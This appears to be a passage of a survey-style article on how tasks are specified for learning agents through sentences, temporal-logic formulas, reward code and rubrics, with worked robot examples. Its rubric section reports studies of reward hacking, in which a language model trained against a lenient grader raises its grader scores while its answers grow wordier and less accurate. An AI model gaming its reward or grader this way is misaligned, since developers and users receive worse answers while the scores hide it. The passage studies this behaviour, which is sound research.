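# Specifying tasks for learning systems in natural language, logical formulas and programs

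## What does it mean to specify a task for a learner?

A task specification is a statement of a task that someone uses to train, instruct or judge a learning system. The learner may be a character in a simulated world, a robot or a language model. The statement may be an ordinary sentence, a formula in a formal logic, or an executable program, such as a suite of software tests or code that computes a reward.

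The question of how to specify a task hardly arises in conventional programming, because the programmer writes out the steps. In machine learning, as Roy (2024) explains in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, designers instead define objectives and curate data, and an optimisation algorithm finds the network weights. Designers therefore have to express what they want through the objective. Roy calls giving an agent its reward function "reward specification". He notes that many researchers never face this problem because they report results on benchmarks with ready-made reward functions. People building real applications have to specify the reward themselves, and how they do so can determine whether the project works.

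### Agents, rewards and policies

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by acting and collecting numerical rewards. The system is called the agent, and whatever it acts on is called the environment. For example, the agent might be a small robot on a floor divided into squares. One square holds a key, another holds a door, and a few are under water. At each step the robot moves to a neighbouring square.

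The usual mathematical model of such an environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) writes it as a tuple ⟨S, A, p, r, γ, μ⟩. S is the set of states, here the squares where the robot can stand, and A is the set of actions, here the four moves. The function p gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. For example, on a slippery floor, a move north might end one square to the east one time in ten. The function r is the reward, γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and μ gives the probabilities of the starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on the route that led there.

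The reward function scores each step. It might give 1 for arriving at the door and 0 for any other move. This is a Markov reward because it depends only on the latest transition, so the robot gets 1 at the door whether or not it has been to the key, unless the state records that. The reward function is also code. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) points out that agents have no natural sense of reward, so somebody has to program it, even for a robot in the real world.

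A policy, written π, is the rule the agent uses to choose its next action. For the robot it could be a table with one move per square, but in practice it is usually a neural network. The agent tries to learn the policy with the highest expected discounted return, E[Σ γᵗ rₜ], where the return is the sum of all rewards with later ones counting for less. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the episode ends at the door. A reward of 1 on the tenth step is worth 0.9⁹, about 0.39, and the same reward on the twentieth step is worth about 0.14. The robot will therefore learn to take the short route, even without a separate reward for speed.

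A policy trained on one reward learns one task. A task-conditioned policy, π(a | s, g), also takes the task specification g as input, so one network can direct the agent to the key when g is "key" and to the door when g is "door". The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an agent whose policy chooses an action based on the current goal, and which computes its reward by comparing its state with that goal.

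These terms also apply fairly well to language models. The state is the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the reward might be 1 if the finished program passes its tests.

### What the task is, and how the designer conveys it

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes a thought experiment about Alice and Bob, a learning agent who will maximise whatever reward he receives. Alice first thinks of a task, which raises the task-definition question of what a task is. She then builds a reward function to convey the task to Bob, which raises the task-expression question of which learning signal can convey it. The paper treats reward as an answer only to the second question, as a language in which Alice tells Bob the task. Alice may know every detail of the environment, while Bob knows only what he can perceive and what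 he learns by trying things.

Separating the task from the reward lets us ask whether the reward conveys the task. We could not ask this if the reward defined the task, because the reward would then be correct by definition.

Judging whether a reward function captures a task requires a definition of the task that does not mention reward. The obvious definition, "reach the goal as quickly as possible", leaves out too much. Abel and colleagues consider a textbook grid of four squares by three, with a goal in one square and a fire in another. Walking straight into the fire and standing at the start forever are both suboptimal, and this definition does not distinguish between them, though the person setting the task would surely prefer the agent to stand still. The paper therefore proposes three richer definitions: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering of policies from great to awful,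 or a partial ordering of trajectories (sequences of states and actions). An ordering of trajectories can express a task like "get to the goal safely within thirty steps, or failing that to the subgoal within twenty". Under each definition, there are tasks that no Markov reward can express.

Sentences, formulas and programs can either define a task or express one that is defined some other way. A test suite may be the only definition available to an engineer who inherits it, even though the customer sees it as one attempt to express what they want. Abel and colleagues mention temporal logic among the other possible notions of task. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) instead uses it as an intermediate representation from which a reward can be derived. Abel and colleagues also warn that if Alice's own idea of the task is a description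 in natural language, a reward function may fail to convey it, because the two work at such different levels of abstraction.

### Three uses of a specification

One use of a task specification is as an input to the policy. A person types a sentence and a task-conditioned policy acts on it, so the person can change the policy's behaviour by typing a new sentence, without retraining it.

A specification can also be the source of the training signal, in which case something has to turn it into numbers during learning. Drawing on an earlier distinction, Abel and colleagues separate numbers that define the task from "bread crumbs" that make it quicker to learn, such as a small bonus for each step towards the key. Potential-based shaping, a standard method, gives each state a score Φ and adds the discounted change in that score to the reward. Parac and colleagues recall that this leaves the optimal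 policy unchanged. A good part of a reward function's code may therefore have no bearing on what the task is, which makes the task harder to identify from the code.

Finally, people can use a specification to test a trained policy. They run the policy and check a record of its behaviour against the specification. In robotics, a single formula often serves several purposes. *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues, 2019) lists planning, where software computes a course of action that satisfies the formula, and model checking, where software searches a model of the system for violations.

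The specification can take a different form for each of these uses. In Parac and colleagues' system, a person supplies a sentence and a language model converts it into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that tracks how much of the task is done. The automaton generates the rewards. The policy receives the state of the environment and an estimate of the automaton's current state, but never the sentence itself. "Trained from natural language" fairly describes both this system and one whose policy reads the sentence at every step, though the two would fail at different points.

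### One task in four forms

Here is a task for the robot, as a sentence:

*Fetch the key, then go to the door, and never step in the water.*

To write the task more formally, one must first choose atomic propositions, the basic yes-or-no statements about the current situation. Here, *key*, *door* and *water* are enough. A labelling function then maps each state to the set of propositions that are true in it. The key's square gets {key}, a flooded square gets {water}, and bare floor gets the empty set. The formal versions of the task use these labels and no other information about the state.

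The labelling function is a few lines of code in a simulator, where it can read the coordinates, but it is hard to build when the input comes from a camera. Parac and colleagues observe that engineers normally have to build it by hand for each environment, and they instead use a vision-language model, a network that takes both images and text. Because that model makes mistakes, they estimate how often it reports each proposition correctly and incorrectly, and they keep a probability for each state of the automaton, whereas with a perfect labeller they could be certain of the state. The labels also depend on choices of meaning that don't appear in the formula. For example, *key* could be true when the robot stands on the key's square, or only when it grips the key.

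The logic that roboticists use most for such requirements, according to *Towards A Catalogue of Requirement Patterns for Space Robotic Missions* (2025), is linear temporal logic (LTL), a logic for statements about sequences of events. In LTL the task becomes:

F(key ∧ F door) ∧ G ¬water

F means "at some point from now on", G means "at every point from now on", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". The formula is true when *key* is true at some point, *door* is true at that point or later, and *water* is false at every point.

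The automaton for the same task has four states and starts in "no key". Each column gives the next state when the named proposition is true, with *water* overriding the others. If none is true, the state stays the same.

| State | key | door | water |
|---|---|---|---|
| No key | Has key | No key | Failed |
| Has key | Has key | Done | Failed |
| Done | Done | Done | Failed |
| Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |

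If the key is at the door, both propositions are true at once and the automaton goes straight from "no key" to "done". A run succeeds if it finishes in "done". Adding a reward to the transition into "done" turns the automaton into a reward machine, which outputs rewards as it changes state.

As a program, the task is a check on a recording of the robot's run, with one set of labels per step:

```python
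def passes(recording):
    has_key = False
    done = False
    for labels in recording:
        if "water" in labels:
            return False
        if "key" in labels:
            has_key = True
        if has_key and "door" in labels:
            done = True
    return done
```

### What the sentence leaves open

Suppose a robot is told to fetch the key, go to the door and never enter water. It fetches the key, reaches the door, and then rolls through a puddle on the way back to its charger. Some readers would say it disobeyed, because "never" has no time limit. Others would say it complied, because the task ended at the door. The English supports both readings, and most speakers would not notice the ambiguity until a case like this arose.

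The formula above takes the side of "never", because G covers the whole future. To let the robot paddle afterwards, the author has to write a different formula, with the operator U for "until":

¬water U (key ∧ (¬water U door))

This requires dry squares until the key and then until the door (provided that neither the key nor the door is in water). In the automaton, one entry changes, so that *water* now leads from "done" back to "done". In the program, one line changes from `done = True` to `return True`. The two readings are familiar enough that Menghi and colleagues list them separately in their catalogue of 22 mission patterns, as "global avoidance" and "past avoidance".

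The program also contains a decision about how long the prohibition applies. A recording ends, so "never" can only mean "not before the recording stopped". LTL in its usual form describes infinite sequences, and no finite run can confirm that the robot will stay dry. Toro Icarte and colleagues use a similar task, bringing coffee to an office without breaking any decorations. Their reward machine ends the episode on delivery, so anything the agent might break afterwards does not count. The choice of when to end an episode therefore also sets the scope of the prohibition, and someone who thinks of it as a technical setting could set that scope without meaning to.

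A formal notation forces the writer to choose one meaning, but not necessarily the intended one. Menghi and colleagues show this with the request that a robot visit the kitchen and the office, which may or may not imply an order. If it does, an expert might write F(kitchen ∧ F office), but this formula also accepts a robot that goes to the office, then the kitchen, then the office again. Ruling that out requires adding (¬office) U kitchen. The key-and-door formula is loose in the same way, because it accepts a robot that goes to the door, finds it has no key and comes back with one. This is harmless for most doors, but the same looseness would matter for a robot that must be disinfected before it enters a ward. Ambiguous English requests are also common in practice. Menghi and colleagues collected 441 mission requirements, nearly all from robot development environments in practical use, and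 found most of them ambiguous.

### Interpretability, compositionality and expressiveness

Three properties serve to compare the forms.

Interpretability is how easily a person can tell from a specification which behaviour satisfies it. (Elsewhere in machine learning, the word usually concerns the insides of a trained network.) The sentence about the key looks like the most interpretable of the four forms, but two careful readers may still understand it as different tasks, so a specification can be easy to read without readers agreeing on what it means.

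A form is compositional if the meaning of a whole follows from the meanings of its parts and the way they are joined. To keep the robot off the carpet as well, we can append ∧ G ¬carpet without changing the meaning of the rest of the formula. English is also compositional, but less strictly. In the puddle example, it is unclear how much of the sentence "never" applies to. Even when a form is compositional, an agent trained on the parts may still fail on a new combination of them. The ability to handle new combinations, called compositional generalisation, is a property of the learner, and only experiments can establish it.

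Expressiveness is the range of tasks that a form of specification can state exactly. Abel and colleagues show that on a grid where the state is only the robot's position, no Markov reward can single out the policies that always move in one direction, whichever direction that is. A few lines of code in a general-purpose programming language can check for this. But this greater range reduces interpretability, because when code can compute almost anything, its behavior can be very hard to predict by reading it.

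### Two early ideas

People have wanted to instruct machines by telling them things for almost as long as artificial intelligence has existed. McCarthy (1959), in *Programs with Common Sense*, proposed a program called the Advice Taker, whose behaviour people would improve "merely by making statements to it". In his example, a man at his desk has to get to the airport. The premise want(at(I, airport)) states the task, and others record where the desk and the car are and where one can walk or drive. From sixteen premises, the program was to deduce that the first thing to do is walk to the car. McCarthy had not started programming it, and he left open how the machine would pick the relevant premises from all those it had stored.

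He began there because he thought a program can learn only what it is capable of being told. He also compared telling a machine things in imperatives with telling it in declarative sentences. Imperatives lay out a procedure that runs quickly and assumes no prior knowledge. Declarative sentences can draw on what the machine already knows, and their meaning depends less on their order, so it is easier to add something later. The comparison fits the robot fairly well, since the ban on carpet can go at either end of the formula, but in the checking program someone has to find the right line for it, inside the loop and before the function returns.

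Nearly sixty years later, Littman and colleagues described reinforcement learning in programming terms. The MDP is the input, the reward function is the program, the policy is the output, and learning is the process that interprets the program. The analogy is loose in one respect, since an interpreter executes its program exactly, while a learner may settle for a policy that merely scores well. But it gives a clear standard for a good specification, which is that the same program should work on every input. Reward functions often fail to meet this standard. In one small example from their paper, the agent should choose a route that risks a slip over one that is certain to pass through a bad state. A suitable penalty for bad states makes the agent do this when the chance of a slip is 0.1, but no penalty does when the chance is 0.3, even though the task is the same.

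## How does an agent learn a task from a sentence?

An agent that follows instructions has a task-conditioned policy that takes a sentence as an extra input. Neural networks compute with numbers, so an encoder first turns the sentence into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. The policy combines this vector with the current observation and chooses an action. In training, the agent attempts many instructions and gets a reward when it carries out the one it was given.

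### From the sentence to the action

Suppose the key-and-door robot sees the floor through a camera and receives the sentence "go to the door". Zhang, Koziak and Guo (2026), in *Select-to-Act*, describe a typical way to encode such a sentence. They pass each sentence through MiniLM, a small pretrained language model, and then through a small trainable network. The output is a vector of the same length as the one that represents the agent's state, so the two are easy to compare. They keep MiniLM's weights fixed because adjusting a language model during reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute and the noisy updates can destabilise it.

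The encoder has to preserve word order. Kaplan, Sauer and Sosa (2017), in *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks to decide whether a sentence described a pair of frames from the video game Breakout. An encoder that only counted words did barely better than guessing from the base rates, since it could not tell "the ball is to the right of the paddle" from "the paddle is to the right of the ball". Encoders that processed the words in sequence had an error rate of about 4%.

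The policy then needs a way to combine the sentence with the image. Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, use the sentence to adjust each layer of the image network:

hₖ = ReLU((1 + γₖ) ⊙ (Wₖ ∗ hₖ₋₁) + βₖ)

Here hₖ₋₁ is the output of the previous layer, Wₖ is a set of image filters, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The network computes γₖ (unrelated to the discount factor) and βₖ from the sentence vector and uses them to scale and shift each image feature. A sentence about red blocks could therefore strengthen the features that respond to red.

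In each training cycle, the software draws an instruction c and a starting position, the policy acts for an episode, and a reward function scores the episode against that instruction. An update makes the well-rewarded actions more likely. The policy still maximises an expected return, E[Σ γᵗ r(c, sₜ)], but the reward now depends on c and the expectation also averages over instructions. The policy learns what "door" means only because going to the door is rewarded under some instructions and not under others. If the right action during training never depends on the wording, a policy that ignores the sentence will score just as well.

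One vector can be a poor summary of a long text. Zhang and colleagues study a game that comes with several written tips, each useful at a different stage. In their agent, a selector scores every tip against the current state and picks one, and a second policy then acts on that tip for a fixed number of steps. The selector learns from the total reward over those steps.

### Hand-written and learned checks

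The cycle above assumes a reward function that checks whether the agent has carried out an instruction. A programmer can write one for "go to the door" in a single line that compares coordinates, but covering a whole language requires writing an interpreter. Bahdanau and colleagues give the example "build an L-like shape from red blocks". The code has to accept every arrangement that satisfies this instruction, including those with the L in different places and orientations or with irrelevant blue blocks present.

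The code also has to define what the words mean. In one task, 990 possible instructions specify spatial relations, such as a red circle north of a blue square. Its designers had to decide whether a block in the top corner of the grid counts as "above" one in the bottom corner. They arbitrarily required the two to be adjacent, which someone typing the instruction would have no way of knowing.

Kaplan and colleagues faced a similar problem in Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player scores nothing until reaching a key. A standard learning algorithm still scored 0 after more than 200 million frames. They wrote a list of English instructions ("climb down the ladder", "jump to the rope") and trained a network on 15,000 frames to recognise when the agent had completed each one. The network turns the frames and the instruction into vectors and counts the instruction as done if their dot product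 is positive. The agent then gets a small bonus and moves on to the next instruction. Their best agent scored 3,500, against 2,500 for the best agent on the public leaderboard at the time. However, the network still depended on hand-written image-matching code, which labelled the 15,000 training frames. The game's score also remained part of the reward, so the instructions served more as hints than as a definition of the task.

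AGILE, the method that Bahdanau and colleagues propose, learns from examples how to check whether an instruction has been carried out. A second network, the reward model, estimates the probability D(c, s) that state s satisfies instruction c, and the agent receives a reward of 1 whenever this exceeds 0.5. The positive examples are instructions paired with correct final states. The negative examples are states that the agent itself reaches, but as the agent improves, many of these are successes mislabeled as failures. Bahdanau and colleagues therefore discard the 75% of the agent's states with the highest D and use only the rest as negatives. When they discarded fewer, performance began to deteriorate after 100 to 200 million steps.

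On the spatial relations, AGILE succeeded in 99.5% of episodes, and the best agent with a hand-written reward succeeded in 99.9%. AGILE did equally well on a held-out tenth of the instructions. Its best results took more than 100,000 examples, and with 8,000 it succeeded in only 60% of episodes. In a harder task, the agent had to build shapes. Bahdanau and colleagues wrote no reward code for this task and judged 200 final states by eye. The agent built the right shape in 92% of episodes with four blocks, but in only 24% of those with eight, where blocks of another colour got in the way.

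AGILE learns what an instruction means separately from how to carry it out. To test whether this helps, Bahdanau and colleagues made red squares immovable after training. Success on instructions that mention red squares fell from 98% to 52%. Training the agent further with the reward model frozen raised it to 69.3%, without new examples of completed tasks.

The reward model takes only one state at a time as input, so, like any Markov reward, its output cannot depend on the route the agent took. A policy could receive the whole key-and-door sentence, including the prohibition on crossing water, and still earn full reward after crossing it.

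### Matching images with text

A vision-language model can supply the reward without any examples of the task. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used CLIP, a pair of encoders that map images and captions into the same vector space and place matching pairs close together. The reward for a state is the cosine of the angle between the vector for the sentence, L, and the vector for an image of the state, I:

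R(s) = (L · I) / (‖L‖ ‖I‖)

The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Given the sentence "a humanoid robot kneeling", a simulated robot gets a higher reward at each step the more its picture resembles that caption. An optional refinement adds a baseline sentence, "a humanoid robot", and gives more weight to the direction from the baseline to the goal. This reduces the influence of features of the picture unrelated to kneeling.

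The robot learned five of eight poses with 100% success, including kneeling, the splits and the lotus position. It succeeded 64% of the time at putting its hands on its hips, and never at standing on one leg or crossing its arms. A run counted as a success if a single human rater judged that the robot held the pose for at least half of the time, and Rocamonde and colleagues concede that this protocol may be biased. The robot learned the poses only with the largest public CLIP model. The method also failed on a simple car-on-a-hill simulation until the researchers gave the hill and the car realistic textures, probably because CLIP had been trained on images that looked nothing like the original graphics.

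These results date from 2023, and vision-language models have improved a great deal since. But a reward computed from a single image has the same limitation as AGILE, however good the model is. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023) describes RoboCLIP, which avoids this by comparing the sentence with a video of the whole run. The paper also mentions using a language model to translate the sentence into reward code.

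### Grading against a rubric

When the agent is itself a language model, it already takes sentences as input, and the difficulty lies almost entirely in the reward. A program can check a sum or run the tests on a piece of code, but it cannot check whether medical advice is sound. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, therefore give each question its own rubric. A language model writes 7 to 20 criteria with a reference answer in front of it, and a second model, the grader, decides which of them a response meets. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

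r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Here wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 otherwise. With a single criterion, such as "passes the tests", the formula reduces to the ordinary reward for a checkable answer.

In one of their examples, the question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 mEq, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because rapid overcorrection is dangerous. The table shows how a response would score if it restated the patient's data, correctly calculated 780 mEq and recommended giving all of it with no warning. The scoring uses the training weights, which are 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall.

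| Criterion (shortened) | Weight | Strict grader | Lenient grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the right formula | 1.0 | Met | Met |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | Not met | Not met |
| Explains why the first dose is partial | 0.7 | Not met | Not met |
| Shows the steps to 780 mEq, then notes the lower dose | 0.7 | Not met | Met |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | Met | Met |
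| Interprets the base deficit | 0.3 | Not met | Not met |
| Avoids giving the full amount without a warning | 0.9 | Not met | Not met |
| **Reward** | **5.3** | **1.7 / 5.3 = 0.32** | **2.4 / 5.3 = 0.45** |

A response that recommends five times the reference dose still earns about a third of the maximum score. This may not matter much, because the training algorithm samples 16 responses to each question and favours those that score above the group's average. A careful response that omits only the optional point would score 5.0 / 5.3 = 0.94. But if the other 15 responses score even lower than the dangerous one, training will reinforce the dangerous one.

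Gunjal and colleagues tested the method on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. A small model scored 35.9% when trained with rubrics, 23.9% when the grader instead rated each response from 1 to 10, and 31.7% when the grader gave that rating after also seeing the reference answer. Rubrics written without a reference answer gave 32.0%, so a good part of the benefit came from the reference. In these runs the grader used the rubric to give one overall rating, which worked better than the weighted sum. The weights mattered little, as removing the category labels raised the score slightly, from 37.2% to 38.8%. These figures should all be treated with caution because GPT-4o-mini was the grader in both training and the final evaluation.

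Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show why the choice of grader matters. They trained a model with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and had three stronger models check the grader's decisions. On medical questions, the three checkers unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria newly marked as met at checkpoints early in training, and 65% at later ones. With a better grader, GPT-OSS-120B, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common mistake, about a third of the total, was accepting a response that met only one part of a multi-part criterion, as the lenient grader does in the table.

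A good grader does not make up for a rubric that leaves things out. In the medical run with the better grader, strong judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model's responses on 85.8% of questions, but judges of the same kind without the rubric preferred the untrained model's on 78.4%. The trained model's responses were more complete, but also much wordier and less accurate. Mahmoud and colleagues found that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% rewarded being correct or leaving something out. They think this imbalance explains the result, though their evidence is correlational.

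Other work points to the same problem and tries to fix it by changing the rubric during training. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the rubric score kept rising while an independent measure of quality peaked and then fell, by 22 points on one benchmark of research questions. *EvoRubrics* (2026) trains the model that writes the rubrics alongside the model that answers, so that the criteria keep separating good responses from bad ones. *RARE* (2026) replaces only the criteria that no longer separate good responses from bad ones.

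### Written instructions and principles

Before this grading starts, a language model usually goes through instruction tuning. A pretrained model has learned to continue text, so it may continue a question with more questions. Developers collect instructions with good responses and train the model to predict each response from its instruction. This stage needs no reward function because the responses show how to carry out the instructions, but the model can only imitate these examples. In the HealthBench comparison, the small model scored 20.4% after training on expert answers alone, compared with 35.9% with rubrics. However, a test scored by rubrics may favour a model trained on them.

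Developers then often train the model on human preferences. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning raises the predicted score. This saves people from having to write down what makes a response good, but it leaves no written standard to inspect afterwards. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, criticize the use of a single opaque score for this reason and credit Constitutional AI, a 2022 method, with pioneering the use of explicit written principles instead.

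A constitution here is a list of principles in ordinary language that apply to every request. A model uses the principles to critique responses or choose between them. These judgements become preference labels or scores, and the policy learns from them as it would from human feedback. The principles are a source of the training signal, while the user's request is the input to the policy. In the finished system, two prose task specifications apply at once, the principles and the request, and the user may have seen only the request.

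Shan and Shao treat a constitution as a probability distribution P(R) over possible criteria before anyone has seen the request, and a rubric as a draw from P(R | x), the distribution once the request x is known. A principle such as "be honest about risks" might become, for the bicarbonate question, "explain why the first dose is partial". They offer this as a common vocabulary and do not claim that the systems carry out exact Bayesian calculations. A general principle covers requests that nobody anticipated, but the grader has to work out what it means in each case. Gunjal and colleagues found that training with a fixed list of generic criteria, such as "the response is concise", produced a worse model than training with rubrics written for each question. Their list was far cruder than a real constitution, so this is only weak evidence against general principles.

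Large developers now publish documents of this kind, including OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. Both describe in prose how the company wants its models to behave. Anyone can test a trained model's behaviour against the published text, but readers can't tell from the text alone how the company converted it into examples, grades or rewards, and much can change in that conversion. OpenAI's deliberative alignment (2024), which Shan and Shao put in the same class as Constitutional AI, is one way to do the conversion.

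Mahmoud and colleagues propose a way to measure whether a model has absorbed a rubric or merely learned to score well with its grader. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, sample responses, and compute how likely the same model would be to produce those responses without the rubric. If the average log-probability per token is nearly the same either way, the model already behaves as though the rubric were there. In their four main runs, the correlation between this measure and the stronger judges' scores was between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak grader, the measure also stopped improving around when the real gains did, while the grader's own scores kept climbing. Nothing in the method limits it to rubrics, but they did not try it on a constitution.

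### Do robot models use the sentence?

Many current robot systems are vision-language-action models, single networks that take camera images and an instruction and output movements. Developers usually train them on recorded demonstrations, each labelled with a sentence. Researchers often test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. High scores on LIBERO may not show that a robot understands instructions, because a robot that recognises the scene can often determine what to do without the sentence.

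*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) argues that scores above 90% largely reflect memorised links between training scenes and actions. Its tests vary the objects, their positions, the instruction and the environment. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) changes one factor at a time across seven categories, including camera angle, lighting, layout and instruction wording. The table gives average success rates for two models in four of the categories.

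| Model | Camera | Robot's starting position | Wording | Layout | All seven categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0.8% | 3.5% | 23.0% | 28.5% | 15.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 56.4% | 31.9% | 79.5% | 74.2% | 69.6% |

Newer models do better. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports a model that scores 87.8% overall and 91.2% on changed wording, compared with 98.2% on the original tasks. *RoboSeed* (2026) tested another recent model without extra training and found that it scored 80.03% overall and 83.86% on changed wording, down from 96.75% on standard LIBERO.

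A model can score well on reworded instructions without understanding paraphrases, because the task stays the same and a model that ignored the instruction would do just as well. A more informative test removes the instruction's meaning altogether. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaces every instruction with a generic command such as "do something". With the paper's own steering method added, π0, a widely used robot model, still succeeded on 62.5% of tasks.

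| LIBERO suite | Success with "do something" |
|---|---|
| Object | 96.2% |
| Spatial | 79.0% |
| Long | 69.4% |
| Goal | 5.4% |

The exception is the Goal suite, where the tasks share the same scene and differ only in what the robot should do. The robot can't infer the task from the picture there, and without a real instruction it almost always fails. So this model does use the sentence when the picture isn't enough. The rewording results for OpenVLA-OFT fit the same explanation, with 99.0% on the Object suite and only 53.2% on Goal. It seems that when a model depends on the sentence, it can also depend on the particular phrasing, though the two sets of figures come from different models.

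The training data may explain much of this. *LangGap* (2026) cites an audit that found fewer than 2% of the instructions in these models' training sets were linguistically unique. It also notes that none of the common benchmarks, including LIBERO, is designed to force a model to rely on language. A model trained mostly on scenes that each come with one task and one phrasing gains little in training from learning what the words mean. Teaching it to use them would take demonstrations in which the robot does different things in the same scene, depending on the instruction.

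## How does an agent learn a task from a logical formula?

A logical formula has exact rules for when it is true, whereas an agent given a sentence has to learn most of the sentence's meaning in training. Given a labelling function, software can use these rules to check whether a run satisfies the formula, work out what remains to be done and compute rewards, without any examples of the task. The agent still has to learn which actions lead to success.

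### The grammar and meaning of LTL

Linear temporal logic has a short grammar. Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues (2021), in *LTL2Action*, give it in essentially this form:

φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ ∧ ψ | X φ | φ U ψ

Here p is any atomic proposition, φ and ψ are formulas, X means "next" and U means "until". F φ ("eventually") is short for true U φ, and G φ ("always") is short for ¬F ¬φ.

A formula is true or false at a position i in an infinite sequence of label sets σ₀, σ₁, σ₂ and so on:

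- p is true at i if σᵢ contains p.
- ¬φ is true at i if φ is not, and φ ∧ ψ is true at i if both parts are.
- X φ is true at i if φ is true at i + 1.
- φ U ψ is true at i if ψ is true at some position j ≥ i, and φ is true at every position from i up to, but not including, j.

A run satisfies a formula if the formula is true at position 0. Under the rule for "until", the formula ¬water U door requires the robot to reach the door at some point. It allows the door's square to be wet, because the ban on water covers only the positions before the robot reaches the door.

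Training episodes end, so LTLf adapts LTL to finite traces. The grammar stays the same, but every position must lie within the recording. F door now means that door is true at some step before the recording ends, and G ¬water means that water is false at every recorded step. X φ is false at the last step because there is no next one. The Python check for the key-and-door task computes exactly the LTLf meaning of F(key ∧ F door) ∧ G ¬water.

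### Rewriting the formula as events occur

After each step, software can replace the formula with a new one that states what remains to be done. This operation, known as progression, has one rule for each part of the grammar:

- prog(σ, p) = true if σ contains p, and false otherwise
- prog(σ, ¬φ) = ¬prog(σ, φ)
- prog(σ, φ ∧ ψ) = prog(σ, φ) ∧ prog(σ, ψ)
- prog(σ, X φ) = φ
- prog(σ, φ U ψ) = prog(σ, ψ) ∨ (prog(σ, φ) ∧ (φ U ψ))

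The symbol ∨ means "or". For the formula ¬water U door, if the current labels are {door}, the left side of the "or" becomes true, and so does the whole formula. If they are {water}, both sides become false. On bare floor, the left side is false and the right side reduces to ¬water U door, so the robot still has the same task.

The table shows both readings of the original sentence, after routine simplification, as the robot fetches the key, reaches the door and then rolls through a puddle on its way to the charger.

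| Labels at this step | "Never in the water" | "Dry until the door" |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | F(key ∧ F door) ∧ G ¬water | ¬water U (key ∧ (¬water U door)) |
| none | no change | no change |
| {key} | F door ∧ G ¬water | ¬water U door |
| none | no change | no change |
| {door} | G ¬water | true |
| {water} | false | (already true) |

Vaezipoor and colleagues turn this into a reward. The agent gets 1 when the formula becomes true and −1 when it becomes false, either of which ends the episode, and 0 at every other step. With "dry until the door", the robot gets 1 at the door. With "never in the water", it gets 0 at the door and −1 in the puddle. It gets 0 even if it stays dry forever, because G ¬water can never become true. A robot that never leaves its starting square also gets 0, so this reward gives it no reason to fetch the key. The problem is easy to overlook, since one of the example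 tasks in *LTL2Action* (go to red, then green, and never touch blue) has the same form.

*Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (2026) describes the general restriction that rewards that depend on the formula becoming true work only for the co-safety fragment of LTL, the formulas that a finite run can satisfy permanently. For the robot, one could write the "until" version, or use LTLf and check the formula when the episode ends. Neither option helps much with G F door ("keep coming back to the door"). For such formulas, Vaezipoor and colleagues mention giving a reward after a very large number of steps, such as a million.

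Progression also solves a problem with memory. A reward for "key, then door" depends on history, so an agent that sees only its current square may lack the information to act well. Vaezipoor and colleagues give the policy the remaining formula along with the state, π(a | s, φ), and prove that the best such policy does as well as the best policy with access to the full history. (A policy of this kind can also receive formulas that it never met in training.)

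They also show why the policy should see the whole remaining formula, not just the next subgoal. Their example has two rooms, each with a blue square. One room also has a red square and the other a green square, and the doors lock behind the agent. The task is either "blue, then red" or "blue, then green", with equal probability. An agent that knows only that blue comes next cannot tell which room to enter, so it succeeded half the time. An agent that saw the whole formula earned the maximum reward.

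### From the formula to an automaton

Progression gives a simple way to build an automaton. Start with the original formula, apply every possible set of labels, and treat each distinct result as a state. The "never in the water" formula yields four results:

| Remaining formula | State of the automaton |
|---|---|
| F(key ∧ F door) ∧ G ¬water | No key |
| F door ∧ G ¬water | Has key |
| G ¬water | Done |
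| false | Failed |

These are the same four states as in the hand-made automaton for this task. Each state captures everything about the past that still matters, so the agent must observe the automaton's state as well as its own. For example, when the robot is halfway between the key and the door, the correct move depends on whether it has already been to the key, which its position does not show.

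The number of states can grow quickly. The formula F p₁ ∧ F p₂ ∧ … ∧ F pₙ, which means "visit n places in any order", produces a different remaining formula for each subset of places not yet visited, so three places give 8 states and ten give 1,024. Progressing the formula during the run avoids building all the states in advance, but a learner may still have to deal with many of them.

### Reward machines

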